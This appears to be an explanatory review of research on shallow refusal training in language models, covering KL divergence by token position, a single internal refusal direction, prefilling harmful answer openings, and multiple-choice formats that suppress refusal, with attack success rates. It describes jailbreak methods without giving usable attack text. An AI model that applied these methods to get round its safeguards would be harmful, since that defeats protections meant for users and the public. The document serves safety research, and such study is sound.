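# Why refusal training may be shallow: the evidence from output tokens and internal directions

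## How models are trained to refuse, and two meanings of "shallow"

Chat models such as ChatGPT decline some requests. A request for instructions on breaking into a house will usually get a reply that opens with "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". Developers add this behaviour late in training. They first train a *base model* on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. This model does not consistently decline requests. Further training turns it into an *aligned model*, which follows instructions and refuses harmful ones. *Refusal training* is the part of this further training that deals with harmful requests.

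Many companies publish their models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and anyone who downloads the weights can alter them. If refusal training makes only a small change inside a model, a small intervention may undo it. In June 2024 two groups published evidence that the change is small. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reported that training mostly alters the first few words of an answer. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported that refusal in 13 open chat models depends on a single direction in the model's internal activity. Both findings suggest that refusal training is "shallow", but in different senses, and treating them as the same finding causes much confusion.

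### Writing one token at a time

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one, either the most probable (greedy decoding) or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An answer y, made of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, to a request x therefore has the probability

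P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so one small factor makes it small. Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model assigns probability 0 to the first token of a harmful answer, but probability 1 to each later token once the first is in place. The full answer then has probability 0, so the model looks perfectly safe in ordinary use, but it would write the entire answer if anything supplied the first token.

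### What the training methods reward

In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), people write example requests with good answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable. *Llama 2* (2023), by Touvron and colleagues at Meta, describes this process for an open chat model in unusual detail. Meta stopped at 27,540 examples, some written for helpfulness and some for safety, and computed the training loss only on the tokens of the answer. For a harmful request, the example answer is a refusal, and the loss is lower the better the model predicts each of its tokens from the correct tokens before it. SFT therefore trains the model to imitate a refusal from its first word onward. It doesn't train the model in what to do halfway through a harmful answer unless someone has written an example of that, which people don't naturally do.

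*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) starts from comparisons instead. At Meta, annotators wrote a prompt, saw two responses from different versions of the model and chose the better one. In 18% of the safety comparisons the preferred response was safe and the other was not; in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. Meta threw out every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. A second network, the *reward model*, then learned to give each response a single number, r, by minimising

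−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen response pulls ahead of the rejected one. Touvron and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and for safety, since the two goals can conflict. They then used the scores in two ways. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers and trains on the one with the highest score; in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm updates the weights directly so that high-scoring answers become more probable. What RLHF rewards in a refusal is the verdict on the finished response. One number covers hundreds of tokens, with nothing in it to mark which of them made the response safe, and the model receives scores only for answers that it actually writes.

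*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same kind of pairs but does without the reward model. Write Δ(y) for the change in an answer's log-probability since training began. DPO minimises

−log σ(β × (Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected))),

where β is a constant that sets how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point. If the chosen answer is a refusal and the rejected one is harmful, DPO rewards a widening gap between them. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so Δ is a sum over tokens, and a large shift at the first token counts for exactly as much as many small shifts spread along the answer. None of these objectives includes a term for where in the answer the change should fall. Qi and colleagues put it in much the same way: the usual process does not encode any notion of depth.

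OpenAI has since moved away from rewarding refusal itself. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company's earlier models learned to comply or refuse based on the request, and that the boundary between the two was brittle. In the paper's example, the reasoning model o3 fully answered a drily worded technical question about igniting a firework composition, but refused a blunter version that asked for the same information. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1, one for how well the output follows the safety policy and one for how helpful it is. A plainly unsafe answer gets zero, however useful it is. A bare "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" also scores low, because the helpfulness score favors reasons and safe alternatives. Refusals trained this way are longer and more varied than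 a stock phrase, which matters for detecting them automatically. Most of the basic measurements of shallowness come from open models that predate this method, such as Llama 2 and Gemma.

### Inside the model: layers and directions

The probabilities come out of a stack of *layers*. At the bottom, the model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. This vector is the start of the *residual stream* at that token's position. Each layer reads the stream and adds to it twice. In the notation of Arditi and colleagues, slightly simplified, with x for the vector at one position:

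x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x′ = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) processes each position separately. Layers only add to the stream, so it is a running total of their outputs that every later layer can use. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

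Many researchers think that models represent concepts as *directions* in this space. If a vector r of length 1 represents a concept, the dot product r · x gives the amount of that concept present at a position. Experimenters can test this by adding a multiple of r to the stream, or subtracting the component of x along r, and checking whether the output changes as expected. For refusal, the natural place to look is the last few positions before the reply, where fixed marker tokens close the user's turn and open the model's. Whatever the model has computed about the request by then is available when it produces the first token of its reply.

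### Shallow in position, narrow in representation

*Shallow in position* describes the output. Qi and colleagues call safety alignment shallow if it changes the base model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the answer, enough to produce a basic refusal. Alignment is deep if, when the model is given the first k tokens of a harmful answer, the probability of the remainder stays low for every k, or at least for every k up to some large number. A deeply aligned model therefore returns to a refusal even after a bad start. Measuring this requires access to the model's probabilities, or at least control over how its answer begins, but no theory of the model's internals.

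Refusal is *narrow in representation* if it depends on one direction in the residual stream, or on a few directions or components, so that removing them removes refusal but leaves most other abilities intact. The opposite of narrow in this sense is broad rather than deep. Refusal would be broad if several separate parts of the computation could each produce it on their own, or if it were so entangled with the model's general competence that removing it would ruin the model.

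Neither property implies the other. A model could resume refusing after any number of harmful tokens but rely on the same single direction at every position. Its refusal would be deep in position but narrow in representation, and deleting that direction would disable it throughout the response. Another model could detect harm in a dozen redundant ways that all affect only the choice of the first token. Fixing one weakness may leave the other unchanged, so the evidence for each needs to be weighed separately.

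"Shallow" also has looser uses. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards constructive answers, describes refusal-centred safety as shallow and brittle, meaning that it relies on surface refusal behaviour instead of safe output. Qi and colleagues note that depth may have other dimensions, such as whether safety survives later adaptation of the model. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveys 373 studies of evaluation and safety and addresses the narrow sense. It classes accounts in which training changes the output more than the underlying representations as hypotheses tied to particular models and interventions, which seems the right level of confidence to start from.

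### How researchers score a refusal

Claims of both kinds rest on counting refusals, and the counting is cruder than the percentages suggest. The simplest method searches the answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". It takes little compute and is repeatable, but it counts an answer that apologises and then complies as a refusal, and it counts a refusal in unusual words as compliance. Arditi and colleagues, who use this method, acknowledge that it detects memorised refusals but does not check whether the text is coherent or harmful.

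They therefore add a second score from a *judge model*, Llama Guard 2, which labels each answer safe or unsafe. A judge can recognise a refusal in any wording, but it may also label a garbled or useless answer safe, and it makes errors. Qi and colleagues use GPT-4 as judge on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 rates the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as harmful. Under this strict threshold, an answer rated 4 counts the same as a flat refusal. When somebody is attacking or altering the model, the share of harmful answers is called the *attack success rate* (ASR).

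Arditi and colleagues always take the most probable token and stop after 512 tokens, while Qi and colleagues by default sample at random, within limits, so an ASR from one paper is not comparable with an ASR from the other. Ulurmak and Kurban find the same problem across the field, where organisations differ in their judges, their protocols and the number of attempts they allow an attacker. They also warn that model judges add uncertainty unless someone checks them against human ratings. Comparisons within one study, with the same judge before and after an intervention, are much more reliable.

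### The idea before June 2024

The suspicion that alignment is a thin layer is older than the work on refusal. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". The researchers fine-tuned a base model of 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 examples, and human raters found its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. Only 13 of the examples dealt with harmful or toxic requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it tended to fail where the intent was implicit. The 13 examples taught the model to refuse some harmful requests, but not reliably, and 30 prompts are too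 few to show much more.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the thin layer directly. They had an aligned model answer 1,000 queries, fed the same text to its base model, and recorded at each position how highly the base model ranked the token the aligned model had chosen. For a Llama 2 pair, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. In three pairs of models, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three. Most of these were stylistic, but they included refusal words such as "cannot" and "sorry". The two models' probabilities grew more alike as the answer went on, but part of this must come from the set-up, because the base model was continuing text the aligned model had begun. The queries were not specifically about safety.

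Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, found a related pattern in training that did not involve refusal. They fine-tuned models on biomedical abstracts and used rewritten texts to separate the effects on topic, style and factual content. The shifts in topic and style appeared quickly, were strongest in roughly the first ten tokens, and came through almost in full when only 0.02% of the parameters could change. Factual learning needed far more capacity. Weaker shifts in topic and style at later positions kept growing with more data. In a study of safety training, *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Zhao et al., 2024) compared a safety-trained Llama model with an unsafe one and found the largest differences at the first tokens of the answer.

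The general hypothesis has held up less well as a theory. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" were never defined, and that supporters of the hypothesis cite different facts as evidence: that a few examples are enough, or a few parameters, or a good prompt. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) raises what looks like the more serious problem. Showing that superficial methods *can* align a model to some degree does not establish how superficial ordinary alignment is. For refusal, researchers therefore still need to measure how base and aligned models actually differ.

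The work on internal directions has a separate origin. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, set out a general method for finding directions that correspond to concepts such as honesty or harm, and for steering models with them. They used 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions to extract a direction in the chat model Vicuna-13B that distinguished the two kinds with over 90% accuracy on new examples. The accuracy held up when they added text designed to defeat refusal, even though the model then refused as few as 16% of the harmful requests. In some sense, the model still represented the harm while complying. Amplifying that internal signal raised the worst-case refusal rate to 83%. In another experiment, on Llama 2-Chat, adding a direction for happiness raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 100%. So adding a single vector could already turn off refusal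 in 2023, though nobody had yet isolated a direction for refusal itself.

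## Comparing an aligned model with its base model, token by token

The most direct test of whether refusal training is shallow in position is to give an aligned model and its base model the same text and compare their next-token probabilities at every position of an answer. If training mainly changed the first few tokens, the difference between the two models should be large at the start and drop quickly.

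### The measure

The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. For a request x and an answer y, the divergence at position k is

D(k) = Σ P_aligned(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) × ln [P_aligned(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) / P_base(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)],

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Both models see the same request and the same first k − 1 tokens of the answer. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

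Suppose the vocabulary had only two entries, "refuse" and "comply", and the request is harmful. At position 1 the aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and the base model gives 0.20 and 0.80. Then

D(1) = 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.20) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.80) ≈ 1.557 − 0.074 ≈ 1.48 nats.

Now suppose the first 19 tokens of a harmful answer are already in place. The aligned model gives 0.02 to refusing and 0.98 to complying, and the base model gives 0.01 and 0.99:

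D(20) = 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0139 − 0.0099 ≈ 0.004 nats.

Training has doubled the chance of a refusal at position 20, but the divergence there is more than 300 times smaller than at position 1 because that chance is still very small.

Putting the aligned model first weights each token by how likely the aligned model is to write it. If the base model came first, the divergence at position 1 would be 2.63 nats instead of 1.48. Some researchers average the two orders, as in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), which would give 2.06 here. Because studies differ in this choice, it is safer to compare the shapes of their curves than the heights.

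### The measurement on Llama 2 and Gemma

To apply this to refusal, Qi and colleagues needed harmful answers. Aligned models seldom write them, so the researchers used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer each of the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI. They then computed D(k) at each token of these answers for two pairs of models, Llama-2-7B with its chat version and Gemma-7B with its instruction-tuned version. In both pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

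Qi and colleagues conclude that these models spend most of their KL "budget" for safety on the first few tokens. The metaphor is a little loose. If the aligned model had written the answers, the per-token divergences would add up, on average, to the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole answers. But GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote them, so that sum doesn't hold. The curve shows where the two models differ when reading harmful text, not how training divided up a fixed total.

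Each model's refusals nearly all begin with one or two stock phrases. On HEx-PHI, 96.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and 96.7% of a Gemma 7B chat model's opened with "I am unable". One of the Llama refusals ran to 325 tokens, so its stock opening was a tiny part of the text. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one or two openings that its base model rarely uses, we would expect a large divergence at the first token.

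These counts probably overstate the uniformity somewhat. By default, Qi and colleagues sampled with a top-p setting of 0.6, which restricts each draw to the most probable tokens that together hold 60% of the probability, so an opening token with a probability of 0.6 would come up every time. The models, Llama 2 (2023) and Gemma (2024), are also old. Qi and colleagues chose them because they considered their safety training the closest, among open models, to that of proprietary frontier systems. That was reasonable at the time, but we shouldn't expect the counts to carry over to models that developers have since trained to give reasons and alternatives when they decline.

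After Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples of returning to a refusal from a harmful start, its divergence from the base model at later positions rose to a much higher level. This makes the low values for the original chat model more convincing, because it shows that the measure can detect a difference deep in an answer when training has put one there.

### The same decline on harmless requests

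In the earlier comparison by Lin and colleagues, KL divergence also fell with position on mostly ordinary requests, so a falling curve is not specific to safety. Soon after the fifth token, the aligned model's preferred token was on average among the base model's top five, and towards the end of the answers the base model's probability for that token was close to 1. Qi and colleagues acknowledge the similarity.

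There is good reason to expect this from any training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A base model given only a question may continue with another question, or with a web page on the subject. Twenty tokens of an answer make it clear what kind of text the model is continuing. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) explains the earlier findings in this way, suggesting that a longer context gradually makes up for the difference between the two models. *Nudging* (2024) points to the base model's uncertainty as a related factor. In pairs built on Llama-2-70b, Gemma-2-27b and OLMo-7b, the aligned model disagreed with its base model more often where the base model was uncertain about the next token. Such uncertainty is likely at the start of an answer, where many continuations are possible.

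Some of the high divergence at the first few tokens must come from something other than safety training, because the aligned models in Qi and colleagues' pairs had also learned to follow instructions, adopt a polite tone and format their replies.

This matters less for the later positions, though. In an ordinary answer, convergence is harmless, since both models should continue with a good reply. In a harmful answer, an aligned model with deep safety training should break off and refuse, while a base model usually would not. Their predictions should therefore stay different for as long as the harmful text continues. Their convergence on such text is the real evidence for shallowness, whatever the reason for the high divergence at the first tokens.

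When comparing studies, it is easy to overlook which text each one used. For example, *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its pre-trained counterpart on safe answers that the instruct model wrote to harmful questions. It looks for "safety tokens", whose probabilities differ most between the two models. This identifies the tokens that training taught the model to rely on when it behaves safely. It provides little evidence about what the model would do in the middle of a harmful answer, because the data contain no harmful answers.

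The effects of position and wording are also hard to separate. A high divergence at "cannot" may come from the word itself or from its usual position near the start of an answer. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* corrects for this by computing the average divergence at each position and subtracting it from the divergence of each kind of token that occurs there. The paper applies this correction to the first 512 positions of 500 answers to harmful prompts, but it compares a model with and without extra context in its prompt. The correction would be equally suitable for comparing an aligned model with its base model.

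A low curve can also hide differences that are small but complicated. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* retrained only the last step of a Llama 2 base model, which converts the final vector into token probabilities, to imitate the chat version. Over 100 test samples, this brought the divergence close to zero for roughly the first ten tokens, where the gap had been widest. The later gaps were smaller, but retraining the last step didn't close them. The modified model stopped giving unsafe answers to a set of harmful requests, just as the chat model did, but recovered on average only 58% of the chat model's gain on mathematics problems. Judging by direct requests alone, safety seems to be a more superficial part of what the chat training taught than mathematics.

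### Later models

Repeating the measurement requires the full token probabilities of both models. In practice, this is possible only for model families whose developers publish both the base and aligned models, which excludes most of the systems that people use through a company's website.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly repeating the earlier measurement. On HEx-PHI, with a Llama 3.1 8B model, the divergence started at about 1.8 nats and fell to about 0.5. The curve has a similar shape to the earlier one, but 0.5 nats is well above zero. In the two-option example, a divergence of 0.5 nats at position 20 would mean that training had raised the chance of a refusal from 1% to about 22%. With a real vocabulary, the same divergence could come entirely from punctuation and layout.

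Bach and colleagues counted *base-favoured tokens*, which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. The most frequent were formatting marks, punctuation and common words, and few were explicitly harmful. They counted 45 such tokens in harmful contexts and 30 in harmless ones at the first three positions, and 35 and 25 from position 15 onwards. They interpret these tokens as signs of learning that training left unfinished. That interpretation seems too strong, because each model's probabilities sum to 1, so the base model must favour some tokens wherever the two models differ. The comparison between contexts is also uneven, because only the harmful prompts came with adversarial openings. The counts do support the conclusion that the difference between the two models shrinks with position in both kinds of text.

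The paper also names the aligned model inconsistently, as Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one analysis and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in another. If the older model was also used for the divergence curve, some of the gap would reflect a different round of pre-training.

*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure and cites the same idea, but it doesn't repeat the earlier comparison. It trains models to write a short assessment of the user's intent and an explicit decision before replying. Its "base" models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, are chat models that had already been through post-training. Its "unaligned" model is the same chat model with a prompt that asks for the assessment and decision, and its "aligned" model has had reinforcement learning on top. The curves therefore can't show what the original safety training changed.

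The divergence between the aligned and unaligned versions spread over the positions where the assessment would normally be, peaked near those of the decision, and then faded. It was not highest at the first few tokens. Ma and colleagues conclude that their training moved the safety-relevant change from a refusal prefix to the deliberation, which is plausible because they rewarded a decision that comes later in the text. But they measured every curve along the untouched chat model's direct reply to the user, which contains no assessment and no decision. The decision position marked on the same chart comes from separate answers that the trained model wrote itself. The peak is about as far from the start as the decision is in those answers, but the text at the peak was part of the direct reply.

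*SAVeR²* (2026), a training method for reasoning models, reports a stronger contrast. The divergence between its aligned model and the base model stays high throughout on a safety dataset and very low on a general one. This is the pattern one would hope for from deep safety training, and using both datasets in one study addresses the objection that all chat training produces a falling curve. But the result comes from the method's own developers, who treat sustained divergence as a sign of success.

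*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) defines shallow alignment partly by this measurement, requiring a small KL divergence between the aligned and base models at later token positions.

### What a small divergence leaves open

That definition is convenient for proofs, but a model can be close to its base model and still refuse. If both models gave a 90% chance of refusing at position 20, the divergence there would be zero and the model would be fairly safe. A low value shows that training changed the distribution little, so whether that distribution is dangerous depends on what the base model would have done.

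The later positions also come from text that the aligned model would rarely write. In the two-option example, it starts a harmful answer 2% of the time, and a real model may do so far less often. The probabilities at position 20 of such an answer therefore have almost no effect on ordinary conversations. They matter when someone supplies the harmful opening or random sampling happens to produce it.

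Small differences can also accumulate. If the base model had a 0.1% chance of switching to a refusal at each token of a harmful answer, and the aligned model a 1% chance, the divergence at each position would be only about 0.014 nats. That would look like a flat line on a chart that starts at 1.48. Over 200 tokens, though, the base model would switch to a refusal in about 18% of cases and the aligned model in about 87%. Nothing suggests that Llama 2 or Gemma behaves like this, but a curve of average divergences could not rule it out. Testing for it requires fixing the opening of the answer and letting the model write the rest.

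## Experiments that fix the first words of the answer

Anyone who controls the software that runs a model can write the first tokens of its answer and let the model continue, a technique called *prefilling*. It works because nothing in the input marks which tokens of the answer the model generated. If the opening determines the rest, the start of a refusal should make even a base model refuse, and the start of a harmful answer should make an aligned model comply. Qi and colleagues tested both predictions.

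### The start of a refusal, given to a base model

Without prefilling, the Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the HEx-PHI instructions, and the Gemma-7B base model to 85.4%. Qi and colleagues then started each answer with one of five short refusal prefixes, leaving the models' weights unchanged. The rates fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama and between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. The aligned versions' rate was 0% with every prefix, so the prefixes closed most of the gap between the base and aligned models, but not all of it.

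The wording of the prefix made a large difference. With "I apologize", 14.4% of Llama's answers and 14.1% of Gemma's were harmful. With "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates were 2.1% and 1.0%. A model can apologize and then answer in full, but few sensible sentences continue "but I cannot" with instructions. Meaning seems to explain the difference better than length, though the comparison doesn't fully separate the two because the second prefix is also longer.

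Qi and colleagues point out that people who begin a refusal normally go on refusing, and that a base model should have learned this pattern in pre-training. Safety training could therefore just raise the probability of a few refusal prefixes and rely on the base model's existing abilities for the rest of the refusal. The experiment shows that this would work on direct requests, but not that safety training actually works this way. The better evidence for that is the comparison of token probabilities, together with how aligned models behave when their answers start without the usual refusal prefix.

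A low harmfulness rate is also a weaker result than a high refusal rate. A response counted as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the highest harmfulness rating, so a base model could write "I cannot", go off topic, and be scored the same as one that properly refused.

### The start of a harmful answer, given to an aligned model

Suppose an aligned model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.001, and the rest of the answer a probability of 0.9 once that token is in place. The probability of the whole answer is

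0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009,

or less than one in a thousand. If somebody fixes the first token, the probability of the rest is 0.9, a thousand times higher. Now take a second model that also gives the first token 0.001 but gives the rest only 0.001. In a test with a few hundred ordinary requests, both models would probably produce no harmful answers at all. Fixing the first token would separate them immediately.

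Qi and colleagues fixed the first tokens of each aligned model's answer to match one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's harmful answers, then let the model write the rest. The attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from near zero to 42.1% with five tokens fixed, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Most of the increase came with the first five tokens, and the next 35 added only about 15 percentage points. Shallow alignment would produce this pattern, because if a model resists mainly in its first few tokens, fixing later ones should make little further difference.

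The curve also levels off well below 100%. The remaining 43% may include answers that GPT-4 rated 4 instead of 5, answers too poor to be useful, and answers in which the model went back to refusing, but we can't tell from the ASR alone how many of each there were. The base model gave harmful answers in 68.6% of cases with no tokens fixed, so the chat model with 40 tokens of a harmful answer in place was still somewhat safer than its base model was on its own.

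Sampling can also produce a bad opening by chance. In the example with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.9, someone who drew 1,000 answers to the same request would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Qi and colleagues report that repeated sampling under varied settings produced harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat for 54.9% of the HEx-PHI instructions, and they attribute this to shallow alignment. Their explanation is plausible, but the result is less direct evidence than prefilling, because changing the sampling settings affects every position in the answer, not only the first few.

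### Later models and longer openings

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) went beyond forty tokens, fixing up to 2,500 tokens of harmful answers to requests from four benchmarks, including HEx-PHI and AdvBench. The researchers were testing their own defence, but they also measured a range of chat models without it, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model continued the fixed text for 50 tokens, which the researchers searched for refusal phrases.

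On AdvBench, fixing only the first 25 tokens of the answer cut refusal from nearly 100% to below 10%, including for gpt-oss. With 100 tokens fixed, Claude Sonnet 4, which the paper describes as a strong, deeply aligned model, refused less than 25% of the time. With more tokens fixed, its refusal rate fell to between about 0% and 15%, depending on the benchmark and the number of tokens. With 500 tokens fixed, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model refused between 0% and 1.3% of the time across the four benchmarks.

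These figures look worse than those for Llama 2, but they measure something different. Searching for stock phrases has its usual weaknesses, and the 50-token limit also misses any later refusal. An answer that drifts into something harmless counts as a failure to refuse, so a refusal rate of 5% doesn't mean that 95% of the answers were harmful.

In at least one small model, though, most of the missing refusals did turn into harmful answers. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, began Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers with a short affirmative opening, and its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 3%. In a check of the content, 94% of the answers without a refusal were coherent and harmful. Some larger models refused more often under the same treatment, with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 refusing 24% of the time and a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model 15%. The remaining refusal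 rate also depended on the wording, ranging from 0% to 37% across six affirmative openings.

Among these models, all from 2025 or earlier, newer and larger ones were not reliably better at recovering from a harmful opening, even though they refused direct requests almost every time.

### When the answer has to be a single letter

A format instruction can also displace the usual opening, even when nobody writes part of the answer for the model. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, studied this with WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B each question in two forms. One form listed four options and required a single letter as the answer, while the other removed the options and let the model answer freely.

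In the open form, Llama refused in about 10% of its responses and Qwen in about 1%. In the multiple-choice form, both almost never refused, even on questions that Llama had refused most of the time in the open form. Llama also chose the correct letter about as often on those questions as on questions it never refused. A high score on this benchmark is therefore evidence of what a model knows, but it doesn't reliably predict whether the model would refuse the same question in conversation.

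To find out which part of the format was responsible, the researchers measured the probability that Llama's first token would be "I". This is a good stand-in for refusal because Llama began 99.5% of its refusals with "I", but only 1.7% of its other answers. They took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in the open form but answered correctly in the multiple-choice form. With the options listed but no required format, the probability of "I" was about 0.5. Requiring a single-letter answer cut this to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Three different phrasings of the requirement had much the same effect. Only telling the model that the question was multiple-choice left the probability of "I" between 0.34 and 0.52.

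The lower probability of "I" in the multiple-choice form could simply reflect instruction-following, since "I" is not a valid answer when the model must choose A, B, C or D. Epifantsev and colleagues therefore looked at how the two answers form inside Llama. In the open form, the refusal token gained probability gradually from around layer 11. In the multiple-choice form, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18, and the refusal token stayed near zero throughout. The internal activity in the multiple-choice form was also only about a third as closely aligned with a direction associated with refusal as it was in the open form.

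They then disabled the ten attention heads (parallel units within the attention step) that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the refusal token rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05, while that of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65. Disabling random heads in the same layers barely changed either probability. This is some evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the effect is small, since the correct letter was still about 13 times as likely as the refusal token. In Qwen3-8B, refusal did not return. The finding about the format requirement is much better supported than this explanation for it, though both come from only two models of about 8 billion parameters.

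A single-letter answer also leaves the model no later tokens in which to recover, so it is a different kind of failure from continuing a harmful answer for hundreds of tokens, where the model could stop at any point.

### Missing safeguard or ordinary coherence?

The prefilling results could reflect models' tendency to continue a text consistently, which is the main thing pre-training teaches, rather than a lack of safeguards beyond the opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* measured this tendency in two Llama base models, using 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of answer, the probability of the next token in the given text rose sharply after the first few positions and then stayed high. This tendency could explain why a refusal prefix keeps a base model refusing and why a harmful opening keeps an aligned model complying.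 The paper also finds that harmful text appearing after a refusal has begun can redirect the answer, which suggests that position alone does not fully explain the results.

Kwon tested the coherence explanation directly. Each position in these models receives information only from earlier ones, so an opening placed in the answer can't change how the model processed the request. Its effect must arise while the model writes the response. Kwon therefore blocked the early part of the response from attending to the fixed opening. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this raised refusals by 21 percentage points, while removing the same amount of attention from other text did not have this effect.

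Kwon also repeated the blocking in a base model with no safety training, a more informative test because there was no refusal training to suppress. The share of harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%, while in the matched control it stayed at 64%. A 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. The base model's dependence on the opening must therefore have come from ordinary text continuation. Kwon concludes that the same mechanism accounts for most of the effect in aligned models, and that a small part, which the experiments don't fully explain, is specific to safety training.

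Two experiments suggest that an aligned model still has a tendency to refuse when it gives a harmful answer, but that this tendency is outweighed. When Kwon replaced the internal state at the start of the response with the average state from harmful requests, refusal returned in 100% of cases. The average state from harmless requests had the same effect in a control experiment. Apparently, any strong enough disruption stopped the opening from influencing the rest of the response, and the model went back to refusing. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they re-inserted the markers that open the model's turn in the middle of a harmful answer, which made many models refuse again.

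In a gentler intervention, Kwon added a direction representing harm to the model's activations over a window made up of the fixed opening and the next 18 tokens. Adding it over the first half of this window, roughly the first ten tokens, restored refusal to 42%, about as much as adding it everywhere. Adding it at the first position alone restored 9%, and adding it over the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength. The decision therefore appears to depend on several early tokens, not just the first. Random directions also restored some refusal, 14% on average in a related test, so part of the 42% probably comes from disrupting the activations. Kwon ran most of these experiments on a single model with 1.5 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the same pattern holds in much larger models.

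If coherence is the cause, we should see the same behaviour where nothing harmful is involved. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors, some as simple as a wrong sum, either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. The measure was

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the answer / accuracy with the error in the user's message).

If a model reached the right result 80% of the time when the error came from the user, but only 28% when the error was in its own answer, its blind spot would be 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models not specially trained to reason, and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The models could often recognise the mistake, but they left it uncorrected when it was already part of their answer.

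Tsui traces much of this to training data. In ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. Further training on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76%. This suggests that the strength of the pull towards coherent text depends partly on whether the training data includes corrections.

Models can also break away from text that someone else has put in their answers. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples from harmless questions of preference. One model was given an opening in favour of colour-coded folders but went on to recommend text labels. In other cases, models explicitly disowned the inserted words. These examples show that recovery is possible, but not how often it happens.

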